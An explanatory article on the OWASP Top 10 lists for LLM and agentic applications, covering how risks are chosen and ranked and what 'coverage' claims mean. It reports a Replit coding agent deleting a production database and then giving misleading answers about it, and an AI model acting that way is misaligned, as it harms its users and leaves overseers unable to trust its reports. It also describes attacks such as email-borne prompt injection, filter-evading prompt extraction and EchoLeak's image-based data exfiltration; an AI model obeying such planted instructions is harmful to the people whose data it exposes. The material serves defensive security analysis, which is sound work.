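# OWASP-style risk lists for LLM and agentic systems, and how they are used to mark untested risks

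## What OWASP-style AI risk lists are and what "coverage" can mean

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a US non-profit foundation, started in December 2001, that works to make software more secure. Its community publishes open-source tools, documentation and standards. Its best-known publication is the OWASP Top 10, a ranked list of the ten most critical security risks in web applications. The first edition came out in 2003, and the current one, dated 2025, is the eighth. Since 2023 OWASP has also published a Top 10 for applications that use a large language model (LLM), and in December 2025 it added another for AI agents.

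Builders, buyers and testers of AI systems mark each of the ten entries to show what they have dealt with. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference entry for programmers, describes the list as a "coverage checklist" for security teams. OWASP designed the original web list for a more modest purpose.

### An awareness document

OWASP calls the web Top 10 a "standard awareness document", meant to tell developers and their managers what to worry about first. A testing standard, by contrast, needs requirements precise enough that two competent people checking the same application will agree on whether it passes. OWASP publishes a separate document for that, the Application Security Verification Standard. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a commentary from a firm that sells penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), advises customers not to ask for a test "according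 to the Top 10" and firms not to offer one.

Part of the trouble is that the categories are broad. Over the life of the web list, OWASP has added twelve categories and removed only seven, so it has had to merge others to stay at ten. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser, once had its own entry and is now part of Injection. By NVISO's count, half of the categories each cover more than 30 items from CWE, a public catalogue of software weakness types. Readers can therefore learn little about a whole category from one successful probe or a hundred failed ones.

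Some entries are also hard to test at all. In its guidance on using the list as a standard, OWASP acknowledges that the list documents risks "and not necessarily easily testable issues". It gives examples from the 2021 web edition. Insecure Design is beyond the scope of most forms of testing, and checking whether an organisation's logging and monitoring work requires interviewing staff and reviewing a sample of past incident responses. OWASP also says that no tool can comprehensively detect, test or protect against the Top 10, and it discourages vendors from claiming full coverage because the claim is untrue.

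Organisations have nonetheless treated the web list as a de facto standard since 2003. The warning probably applies just as much to the AI lists, because they have the same format and some of their categories, such as Misinformation, are at least as broad as any on the web list.

### The two AI lists

The LLM Top 10 first appeared in August 2023 and had a minor revision that October. According to Real Python, the next edition, titled 2025, dropped model theft and added two entries, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. That edition kept all ten categories but renamed one and moved eight to new positions, based on a practitioners' vote and, for the first time, records of real incidents.

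LLM03 meant Supply Chain in the 2025 edition and means Excessive Agency in the 2026 edition, so a tick beside "LLM03" in a coverage table is ambiguous without the year. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts Unbounded Consumption tenth and Improper Output Handling sixth, but the article's text correctly puts Improper Output Handling tenth. The order below comes from an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Real Python gives the same order, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* agrees on the last four places.

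OWASP (2025) released the Agentic Top 10, whose title is dated 2026, on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work and with input from over 100 people. The prefix ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list. ASI06 appears under two names. It is "Memory & Context Injection" on a slide from the release candidate stage in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a deck by a co-lead of the list. The final name, used in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is "Memory & Context Poisoning".

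The entry on vectors and embeddings concerns retrieval-augmented generation, a technique many applications use to search a store of documents and paste the best matches into the model's input. To search by meaning, the application turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. The table's descriptions condense those of SC Media, Sotiropoulos and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

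| Entry | Category (number in the 2025 edition, if different) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input from a user or an outside document changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data to someone with no right to it. |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency (LLM06) | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action. |
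| LLM04 | Supply Chain (LLM03) | A model, dataset or software part from a third party is flawed, or someone has tampered with it. |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | An attacker corrupts the data that shapes a model and so plants errors, biases or hidden triggers. |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) | Nothing limits use of the model, so an attacker can disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model through its answers. |
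| LLM07 | Misinformation (LLM09) | False output looks credible enough to steer a person, an automated workflow or an agent. |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage) | Users can read back instructions, tool descriptions or policies that the developer meant only for the model. |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Flaws in the store of embeddings let an attacker plant passages or extract other people's. |
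| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling (LLM05) | Other software accepts the model's output without checks and may, for instance, run it as code. |
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent towards the attacker's objective. |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools, within its permissions, to harmful effect. |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or borrows credentials and gains authority it should not have. |
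| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts or other agents that the agent loads while running bring malicious logic with them. |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task. |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false content that the agent later retrieves and treats as true. |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents. |
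| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows as it goes. |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent's output too much and approve something harmful. |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or drifting agent departs from its purpose and works against its owner from inside. |

### Component and actor

OWASP keeps two lists because it distinguishes between an "LLM as a component" and an "LLM as an actor", a distinction Cyber Security News reports from the 2026 edition. When the model is a component, an application sends it text and receives text back, and ordinary code or a person decides what happens next. For example, a help-desk page might use a model to draft replies from the company's manuals. When the model is an actor, it chooses the next step itself. OWASP describes the Agentic Top 10 as a list for agents that "plan, act, and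 make decisions across complex workflows".

The agentic list supplements the LLM list. OWASP tells teams to use both once a model has tools, persistent memory and permission to execute actions, because an agent is still an application with a language model in it. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that AI is moving from models that generate content to agents that act, and that security has to put enforceable limits on what those agents can reach and do.

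Sotiropoulos describes an attack in which an attacker sends a company an email with instructions hidden in the thread. When an employee later asks an AI assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant instead follows the hidden instructions, gathering earlier messages and attachments and sending them out of the company. He classifies this as Agent Goal Hijack. If the assistant could not fetch other messages or send anything, the same hidden text would still be a Prompt Injection, but the likely damage would shrink to a misleading summary.

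Other agentic entries have no counterpart in a system with a single model and no tools, so prompting a chatbot cannot reproduce them. For Cascading Failures, Sotiropoulos describes a detection agent that misclassifies harmless network traffic as an attack. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and start isolating networks and shutting down services, so the company causes its own outage with no attacker present.

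The two lists are less distinct than their names suggest. Excessive Agency is third on the LLM Top 10, yet it concerns models that can take actions, and both lists include supply chain entries. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a help-desk assistant that can only look up an order's status is an agent, since it has a tool but hardly acts. The classification matters because a tester who checks a multi-agent system against the LLM Top 10 alone will produce a table with ten marks and no row for forged messages between agents.

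### Risks, controls and testers

A *risk* is a harm that may happen, weighed by how likely and how bad it is. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular system that lets the harm happen. The OWASP lists consist of kinds of risk, whereas testers mostly find vulnerabilities. For example, Sensitive Information Disclosure is a risk for any company that connects a chatbot to its customer records. If one company's chatbot shows a customer's invoice to anyone who types the invoice number, that chatbot has a vulnerability.

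A *control* is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a risk. For the invoice, it could be a permission check before the lookup, or an alarm when one user requests fifty invoices in a minute. Controls for language models often limit damage rather than prevent the first failure. For Prompt Injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. A developer who follows that advice has a control for Prompt Injection even though injections still succeed. The system would score badly on a test that counts successful injections, but might score well on one that counts harmful actions.

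A *tester* here is any person, team or tool that examines a system for the listed risks, with a stated scope and level of access. In *red teaming*, the tester plays the attacker, which for language models mostly means writing or generating hostile inputs and judging the responses. Testers also do work that involves no attack, such as reading configuration files or contracts.

Testers' access varies widely. A *black-box* tester works from outside, as a customer or an intruder would. NVISO treats this as the default for penetration tests, where an external party can use the application but does not necessarily have its source code or administrative access to its servers. A *white-box* tester can inspect the code, the configuration, the logs and the model's hidden instructions. NVISO notes that an outsider will easily spot an incorrect security header on a website, but will find it difficult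 or impossible to learn whether developers wrote passwords into the source code. With a language model, an outsider who asks for the hidden instructions and gets a plausible page of text cannot be sure, without seeing the original, whether the model disclosed them or made them up.

### Three claims that share one word

"Coverage" can mean that OWASP has put a risk on a list, that a product has a control for the risk, or that a tester has examined a system for it. A vendor that advertises coverage of the OWASP LLM Top 10 could mean any of these, and none of them implies the others.

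An online shop's chatbot might have hidden instructions that contain the refund policy, a description of the tool that looks up orders and, through a developer's carelessness, the password to the order database. OWASP lists this risk as Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08 in the 2026 edition), but the listing doesn't protect the shop, which has no control for it and has never brought in a tester.

Suppose the shop then buys a filter that blocks any reply that repeats the hidden instructions word for word. It can now truthfully claim a control for LLM08, but no one has tested that control. If a user asked the chatbot to translate its instructions into French, the filter would let the translation through.

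A second shop runs the same chatbot without a filter and hires a tester, who asks the chatbot for its instructions and receives them, including the password. LLM08 counts as covered in the tester's report because the tester examined it, even though the system has no control and the result is alarming. If the tester had skipped the category, the shop could not have told from the word "uncovered" whether the reason was a lack of access, a lack of time or something else.

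Controls and tests can also exist where the list has no entry. The 2023 editions had no separate category for leaked instructions. A developer that year could have kept passwords out of a chatbot's instructions and paid someone to try to extract those instructions, but a table built on the list would have had no separate row for either. The 2026 edition changed the categories again. SC Media explains that hidden context now includes developer instructions, tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts) and policy information, as well as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). A tester who tried to extract only the system prompt in 2025 may have covered the old LLM07, but the same test on the same chatbot covers only part of the new LLM08.

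A system with good controls can still appear to fail a test. OWASP advises developers to assume that users could discover the hidden context, to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never to rely on it as the only barrier to a forbidden action. Suppose a third shop does all of this and its tester still extracts every line of the instructions. The shop failed if the tester was checking whether the text came out, but it may well have passed if the tester was checking whether an attacker gained anything by it. A reader who sees "covered" beside LLM08 can't tell which criterion the tester used.

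## How the risks are chosen and ranked

OWASP chooses risk categories based on records of flaws and incidents, the opinions of people who work in security, or both. Its web list relies mainly on records, while its early LLM lists relied almost entirely on opinion. The 2026 LLM edition combines the two in fixed proportions.

### Test data and a survey

For the web list, OWASP asks organisations that test software to contribute their results. Over 40 organisations supplied data for the 2021 edition (OWASP, 2024). Each reported how many applications it had tested in a year, and in how many of them it had found each CWE weakness at least once. Counting applications rather than individual findings keeps automated scanners from dominating the figures, because a scanner may report the same mistake on a thousand pages where a human tester would write it up once.

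OWASP uses these numbers to calculate an incidence rate for each weakness, which is the share of applications tested for it that had it. It also publishes coverage, the share of all applications in the data that contributors tested for that weakness. Suppose contributors submit results for 10,000 applications, test 6,000 of them for a certain weakness and find it in 300. Coverage is 60% and incidence is 5%. If they had tested only 200 applications and found it in 10, incidence would still be 5%, but coverage would be 2%, and a reader would know that the 5% was based on little evidence.

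OWASP filled eight of the ten places in its 2021 list from contributed data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. It explained that the data lags behind new weaknesses, because researchers need time to discover a weakness and work out how to test for it, and toolmakers need more time to build the test into their products. By the time anyone can test for the weakness reliably across thousands of applications, years have probably passed. The survey let practitioners name weaknesses that the tools could not yet find.

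One of the two survey choices was Server-Side Request Forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. It came first in the survey, although testers had found it in relatively few applications. The other was Security Logging and Monitoring Failures, which was included partly because tests miss it. Checking for it requires interviewing staff, so it was unlikely to make the list based on test results.

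### Proposals and votes in 2023 and 2025

OWASP had no comparable data when it began the LLM list in 2023. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Contributors wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting.

OWASP says it drew on brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from professionals who were securing LLM applications for the 2025 edition. According to OWASP, the two new entries followed requests from members. They wanted guidance on securing retrieval-augmented generation, which led to Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and an entry on leaked system prompts, for which OWASP could also cite real exploits. Such requests are a good reason to publish guidance, but they are weaker evidence that a risk is among the ten most serious, because people also ask about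 whatever is new to them.

Different voters answering a slightly different question can rank the same risks very differently. In Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an undated online poll, 169 participants chose the 2023 categories that most concerned them for the immediate future. Insecure Output Handling came first with 40%, followed by Sensitive Information Disclosure with 29%. The percentages add up to 178, so participants could evidently choose more than one category. Prompt Injection came seventh with 13%, whereas OWASP's practitioners have put it first in all three editions. A small online poll is weak evidence about the risks themselves, and a question about immediate concerns may favour problems that people haven't yet dealt with.

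### Drafting and review for the agentic list

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative relied more on named experts. Sotiropoulos lists a core team of nine and an expert review board of eleven, with members from Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Cisco and the US standards agency NIST, among others. The initiative also ran a public consultation, in which Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority took part.

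He describes the evidence as real-world incidents and exploits "integrated with expert views", but gives no weights for the two. For Rogue Agents, he cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. For Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, he gives a scenario with no named victim, in which an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description and the other agents accept it. A single real case shows that a failure can happen, but not whether it should rank second or tenth, so the numbers ASI01 to ASI10 are best read as a rough editorial order.

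### Votes and incident records in 2026

For the 2026 LLM edition, the project team collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and one database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers, which are programs that sort each record into a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to categorize. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

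The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident records for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads regard the list as a consensus product and did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. They said that 25% was enough to move an entry by "a tier" where the vote and the records differed sharply. Neither Help Net Security nor ReversingLabs explains how many places make a tier.

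The table shows the six entries whose changes in rank are most informative, along with what Help Net Security, Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine report about the two inputs. The other four entries each fell one place.

| Category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Practitioners' vote | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | First | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | High | High, in close agreement with the vote |
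| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | High | High |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Drove the rise | Position not reported |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom | Near the top |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Position not reported | Position not reported |

Invicti calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb on the list, but by its own figures Excessive Agency rose three places and Unbounded Consumption rose four. The rise of Excessive Agency is arguably the more important of the two, since it reached third place with support from both inputs. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this entry. Invicti repeats that claim, but elsewhere describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the one entry where the two fully agree. Invicti may mean that Excessive Agency shows the clearest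 agreement among the entries that moved.

Most of the reshuffle comes from four entries. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, and Improper Output Handling fell. The other six kept their 2025 order relative to one another. Supply Chain, for example, went from third to fourth only because Excessive Agency passed it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone judged supply chains to have become safer.

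Improper Output Handling fell the furthest in the ranking, but the risk itself may not have shrunk. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it had become more urgent, and called the change "a relative move on a crowded list". OWASP widened the entry in the same edition. A company that moved its testing budget away from output handling because of the new rank would be misreading the list.

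In August, a reader could also have taken the ranking from an outdated edition. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, reports that OWASP's resources page offered the 2026 edition by 5 August, while on 12 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

### A check on the arithmetic

The weights of 75% and 25% sound like a formula, but a formula also needs units. The simplest candidate is a weighted average of ranks, where the lowest result wins:

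combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the incident records

Prompt Injection came first in the vote. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to OWASP, it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone, so it ranked 11th or below in the incident records. With the vote weighted at 75% and the records at 25%, its combined rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

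Sensitive Information Disclosure did about equally well on both inputs. If it ranked second on both, its combined rank is 2.0, and it should have taken first place. Excessive Agency would also have overtaken Prompt Injection if it ranked third on both, for a combined rank of 3.0. These ranks are assumed, but any entry that placed third or better on both inputs would beat Prompt Injection's 3.5. For Prompt Injection to stay first under this rule, the entry that came second in the vote would have had to rank ninth or lower in the records. That is hard to reconcile with the close agreement that OWASP reports for Sensitive Information Disclosure.

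The published order must therefore rest on something other than averaged ranks. The team may have averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 100, and Prompt Injection scores 100 in the vote and 5 in the records. Its combined score is 75 + 1.25 = 76.25. If Sensitive Information Disclosure scores 60 in the vote and 90 in the records, it gets 45 + 22.5 = 67.5 and stays second. If it scores 75 in the vote instead, it gets 78.75 and takes first place. Because the vote has three times the weight of the records, Prompt Injection stays first only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

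The other possibility is that the project leads used their judgement to keep Prompt Injection first because they thought the incident count was misleading. ReversingLabs reports the leads as saying that the balance between vote and data determines every final ranking, which suggests a calculation with scores. But Invicti says Prompt Injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count. That suggests judgement, since the explanation would have made no difference if a calculation had already put Prompt Injection first.

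An outsider who wants to use the rank as evidence could recompute a score and see how close second place was if they had the vote totals and the number of records per category. When the rank is a judgement, they can only agree or disagree with the reasons.

OWASP's statement about Prompt Injection, the top-ranked risk, also implies that the classifiers used at least one category that had more recorded incidents but is missing from the final ten. If Prompt Injection ranked eleventh or lower in the records, at least ten other categories had more incidents, but the published list has only nine others. The missing category may have been a narrower risk that OWASP later merged into a broader entry, as it did with the subversion of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), now part of Data and Model Poisoning. It may also have been a risk that few people voted for.

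### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count of injection exploits to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the defences are working, and the danger would return if teams stopped maintaining them.

That is possible, but it doesn't fit well with what security specialists believe about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now considered unavoidable, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Invicti says systems are mostly undefended against instructions hidden in images, audio or video. If these accounts are right, successful injections should be fairly common, and strong defence at the point of entry can't be the whole reason they are missing from the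 records.

The explanation is more plausible if the defence comes from the limits OWASP recommends on what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Successful injections would then achieve nothing, and nobody would report them. The records would accurately show how much harm injection did, but not how often it worked.

Other explanations have nothing to do with defence, and the first is how incidents are labelled. Prompt injection is usually an entry point, but people tend to describe an incident by its result. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out customer files, a report may focus on the files and barely mention the email. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency. According to Eric, OWASP's own document has a diagram that arranges the ten entries in rings, from entry points through amplifiers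 to final impacts. If the records mostly describe impacts, ranking all three rings together by incident count will favour the impacts.

The choice of databases could have the same effect. A public vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in named products, which a vendor can fix and customers can patch. If a bank builds its own chatbot and finds that customers can get it to ignore its instructions, there is no named product to list and there are no customers who need to patch it, so the bank will probably change the chatbot without reporting the flaw. The second type of source, a database of AI harms, depends on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it to an AI system, and hidden instructions are easy to miss.

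Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they notice, and new reporting laws may not help much when the attack involves an agent with too many permissions. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the act doesn't cover how a company deploys an agent. If these reports reach public databases, future editions of the list could have much better data on faulty products but hardly any more on agents with too many permissions.

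The classifiers may also have misfiled some records. ReversingLabs, Invicti and Help Net Security give no accuracy figure for them in their accounts of the method. If 5% of the 6,639 records were misfiled, about 330 would be in the wrong category. An error of that size would hardly affect a category with 2,000 records, but it could move one with 100 records by several places. The team also set aside 1,075 records that lacked detail. If reports of injection were more likely to lack detail than reports of, say, stolen data, the injection category lost more than its share of records.

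Finally, voters may overrate prompt injection. It is the oldest and best-known attack on language models and makes for striking demonstrations, but it may cause less harm than its fame suggests. OWASP's explanation doesn't allow for this possibility. It treats a low count as a sign of good defence, and a high count would have confirmed the danger directly, so the count can't be used to check the explanation.

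If strong defences explain the gap, companies' logs should show many attempted injections but few successful ones, and applications with weak defences should suffer far more incidents than well-defended ones. To test whether labelling is to blame, someone could use records OWASP already has, reading a few hundred filed under Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency in full and counting how many began with an injection. Labelling and the choice of databases seem at least as likely as strong defences to account for most of the gap, since both would keep injections out of the records even if nobody had any defences.

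### What the records and the voters each miss

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records. Invicti argues that practitioners still picture a chatbot giving a person a wrong answer, when a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call or steer another agent. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If Invicti is right, the records reflect a change that voters missed, and seventh place is probably still too low.

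But the records may also exaggerate Misinformation, for much the same reasons that they may understate Prompt Injection. False output is easier to notice than a leaked file. Newspapers report on lawyers who cite court cases that a chatbot made up, but a company may never find out that its assistant leaked a file. Vulnerability databases are also unlikely to include wrong answers, so most of the Misinformation records probably came from the single database of AI harms. Misinformation's rank would then depend largely on how much of the total came from that database, and ReversingLabs and Invicti give no breakdown by source.

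A raw count also gives every incident the same weight, so a chatbot that shows one customer another's invoice counts as much as an agent that wipes a database. Unlike the web list's incidence rates, it has no denominator. Nobody knows how many LLM applications were running when the 7,714 incidents took place, or how many of them used retrieval, tools or memory. A category can have few incidents because the risk is small or because few systems have the relevant component. For example, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses can only produce incidents in applications that store embeddings.

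The vote is biased toward the problems voters meet in their jobs. Patel told ReversingLabs that it reflects what practitioners are worried about and focused on, whereas incident data reflects what has caused harm. Most people who vote on a security list work in security, where they routinely deal with leaked data and hijacked accounts. False answers are more likely to be handled by a product manager or a lawyer. This may explain the low vote for Misinformation just as well as any failure to keep up with agents does.

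Many of the people involved with the list also work for companies that sell protection against the risks on it. Eleven companies, most of them security vendors, became the LLM project's first sponsors when OWASP announced the 2025 edition. One of them, Lasso Security, said it both sponsors and contributes to the list, and another, PromptArmor, said it supplies the project with threat intelligence. The 2026 announcement added four more. Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. In his column on the new ranking, Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Bargury, who praised the third place for Excessive Agency, runs technology at a company that secures agents and sits on the review board for the Agentic Top 10.

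None of this shows that vendors skewed the vote. They are worth asking because they see many attacks, and the incident records also supported a high rank for Excessive Agency. Vendors more likely influence how much attention each risk gets, since more people will write and speak about a risk if somebody can sell a filter for it.

Practitioners also disagree for reasons that a single rank does not show. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he is sceptical about the high rank of Excessive Agency. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it will leave companies with a less capable and less secure system. He objects mostly to the remedy, and someone could agree with him and still believe that agents with too much power are causing a lot of damage now. But a voter who shares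 his view would presumably rate the risk lower, and the total would not distinguish that voter from one who thinks the damage is rare.

### Selection without a test

Eight of the ten categories in the 2021 web list covered weaknesses that contributors had already looked for and found in real applications, so some kind of test for them existed. The other two came from a survey and could be included without a test.

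The LLM and agentic lists have no such check. A practitioner can vote for a risk without knowing how to test for it, and a review board can approve one based on a convincing scenario. The incident data added in 2026 doesn't provide this check, because an incident can prove that harm occurred without showing that a tester could have found the problem beforehand. For example, anyone can document a false answer about a refund after an assistant has given it to a customer, but a tester would have had to guess that question from all the ones customers might ask.

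OWASP did not require a risk to have a reliable test before listing it, which was sensible for an awareness document. Such a requirement would have excluded the newest risks, as OWASP's own argument for the web survey implies. But if someone turns the list into a grid, some rows will have no adequate test, however skilled the tester.

The ranks don't help a tester find those rows either. Prompt Injection is first, and anyone with access to a chatbot can start trying it within minutes. Improper Output Handling is last, and a tester can look for much of it with decades-old web security methods, such as checking whether a page runs a script the model wrote. Misinformation is seventh, with a strong incident record but no obvious point at which testing would be complete.

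## What one category contains and how it maps to other lists

The ten entries in each list share a format but name different kinds of things. Prompt Injection is an attack on a system. Improper Output Handling is a weakness in the software around the model, and it exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Excessive Agency means a system has more permission than it needs. If a company lets an agent delete files that it only needs to read, the company has this problem even if the agent never deletes anything. Misinformation is a consequence that can occur without an attacker or a bug in the surrounding software, as when a model invents a refund policy.

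The agentic list also mixes attacks, weaknesses and consequences. Agent Goal Hijack is an attack, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is a weakness and Cascading Failures is a consequence. A few entries are hard to classify. Supply Chain describes where a problem comes from, and Unbounded Consumption could refer to the missing limit, the excessive requests or the resulting bill. Rogue Agents describes a condition with more than one cause. Fidelis Security, which sells threat detection, applies the term to any agent that drifts outside its intended scope, whether or not an attacker compromised it.

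These kinds of entry often form a sequence. An attacker exploits a weakness, the system's permissions determine how far the attack reaches, and somebody suffers the consequence. A serious incident can therefore belong under several entries, one for each stage.

Defences also overlap across categories. Fidelis Security finds that credential handling matters in ASI03, ASI05 and ASI10, and that containing a single bad decision matters in ASI01, ASI02, ASI07 and ASI08. A company that restricts what each agent's credentials can open may therefore improve its protection in all three credential-related categories with one measure. If that measure fails, protection weakens in all three, but a reader would not see this shared dependence from three separate ticks on a checklist.

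### Many attacks under one name

A single entry can also cover attacks that have little in common. *OWASP ASI01*, a guide from Galileo, which sells AI monitoring tools, lists five routes for Agent Goal Hijack: crafted prompts, poisoned documents, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and corrupted external data. A tester who only types hostile prompts into a chat window has tested only the first route, no matter how many prompts they try.

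The attacks also differ in how they unfold. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of threats to agents numbered T1 to T17, describes five scenarios under T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation. In the simplest, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and use its tools to send unauthorised emails. In another, the attacker's instructions are hidden in a tool's output. In a third, the attacker adds small sub-goals over time, so that the agent drifts from its purpose while each step still looks reasonable. In a fourth, the attacker traps the agent in endless self-analysis until it can no longer make decisions, and in the fifth, the attacker interferes with how the agent learns from experience.

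A test made of single messages can't reproduce the gradual version, however many messages the tester sends. The self-analysis trap is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that it wastes computing time without giving the attacker data or triggering a forbidden action. A tester who watches only for those two results would record that the agent had resisted. In the LLM Top 10, the wasted computing time would come under Unbounded Consumption.

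Agent Goal Hijack and Prompt Injection also overlap. Adversa AI, a security vendor, says that a prompt injection affects a single response, whereas a goal hijack changes the objectives an agent pursues. The 2026 edition of the LLM list has weakened this distinction. According to Invicti, Prompt Injection now includes instructions that persist in an agent's memory and can affect every later session that reads from it. OWASP's catalogue had already described goal manipulation as an extension of prompt injection. Two testers could therefore reasonably file the same attack on the same agent under different entries.

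### EchoLeak on both lists

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products, lists it as CVE-2025-32711. It was *zero-click*, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or an attachment.

The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions. It writes a reply in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and includes an image address that contains confidential text from the employee's files. The chat window automatically fetches the image, which sends the confidential text out of the company. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes this as the first confirmed zero-click exploit of its kind in a product in use, and says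 Microsoft patched it in May 2025.

OWASP gave EchoLeak as its example for ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) when it launched the Agentic Top 10. The other rows in the table are inferences from what each entry covers.

| Entry | Part of the incident that fits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The email replaced the employee's request with the attacker's objective. | OWASP's own assignment |
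| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Copilot used its legitimate access to the employee's files on the attacker's behalf. | Inferred, with some support from OWASP's catalogue |
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | The instructions arrived in text that Copilot read as data. | Inferred, and consistent with Wiz's description |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential text left the company. | Inferred |
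| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Copilot could read files that the question did not require. | Inferred, and doubtful |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | The chat window fetched an address that the model had written. | Inferred from the 2026 edition |

OWASP's catalogue supports ASI02 because it lists *agent hijacking*, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then carries out unintended actions, under both Tool Misuse (T2) and Goal Manipulation (T6). Excessive Agency is a doubtful fit because an assistant that answers questions about a person's work needs to read that person's mail and documents. Copilot also didn't need a tool for sending data, since the chat window sent it.

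The last row depends on the edition. Under the 2025 edition, a tester could have argued either way about whether Improper Output Handling covered the chat window. Invicti reports that the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. This change, in August 2026, made the case for placing EchoLeak under the entry much stronger.

The overlap matters when a tester repeats the attack on a repaired system. A successful attack gives evidence about each stage it passes through, but if the attack fails, the later stages may be untested. Suppose a filter removes the email before the assistant reads it. The attack fails, but the tester can't mark every row in the table as passed, because the test never reached the chat window, which may still fetch any address the model writes. To test that stage, the tester would have to skip the email,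 place a harmless image address directly in a reply and watch whether the window requests it.

### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

A tester covering System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) in 2025 had the fairly definite task of trying to make the application reveal its system prompt. Covering Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08 in the 2026 edition) is a much larger task.

According to Invicti, hidden context is everything the application assembles for the model that the user can't see, including tool descriptions and policy text retrieved at runtime. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, that attackers want more than the prompt because they increasingly map a system's logic, tool descriptions and guardrails before they attempt an exploit.

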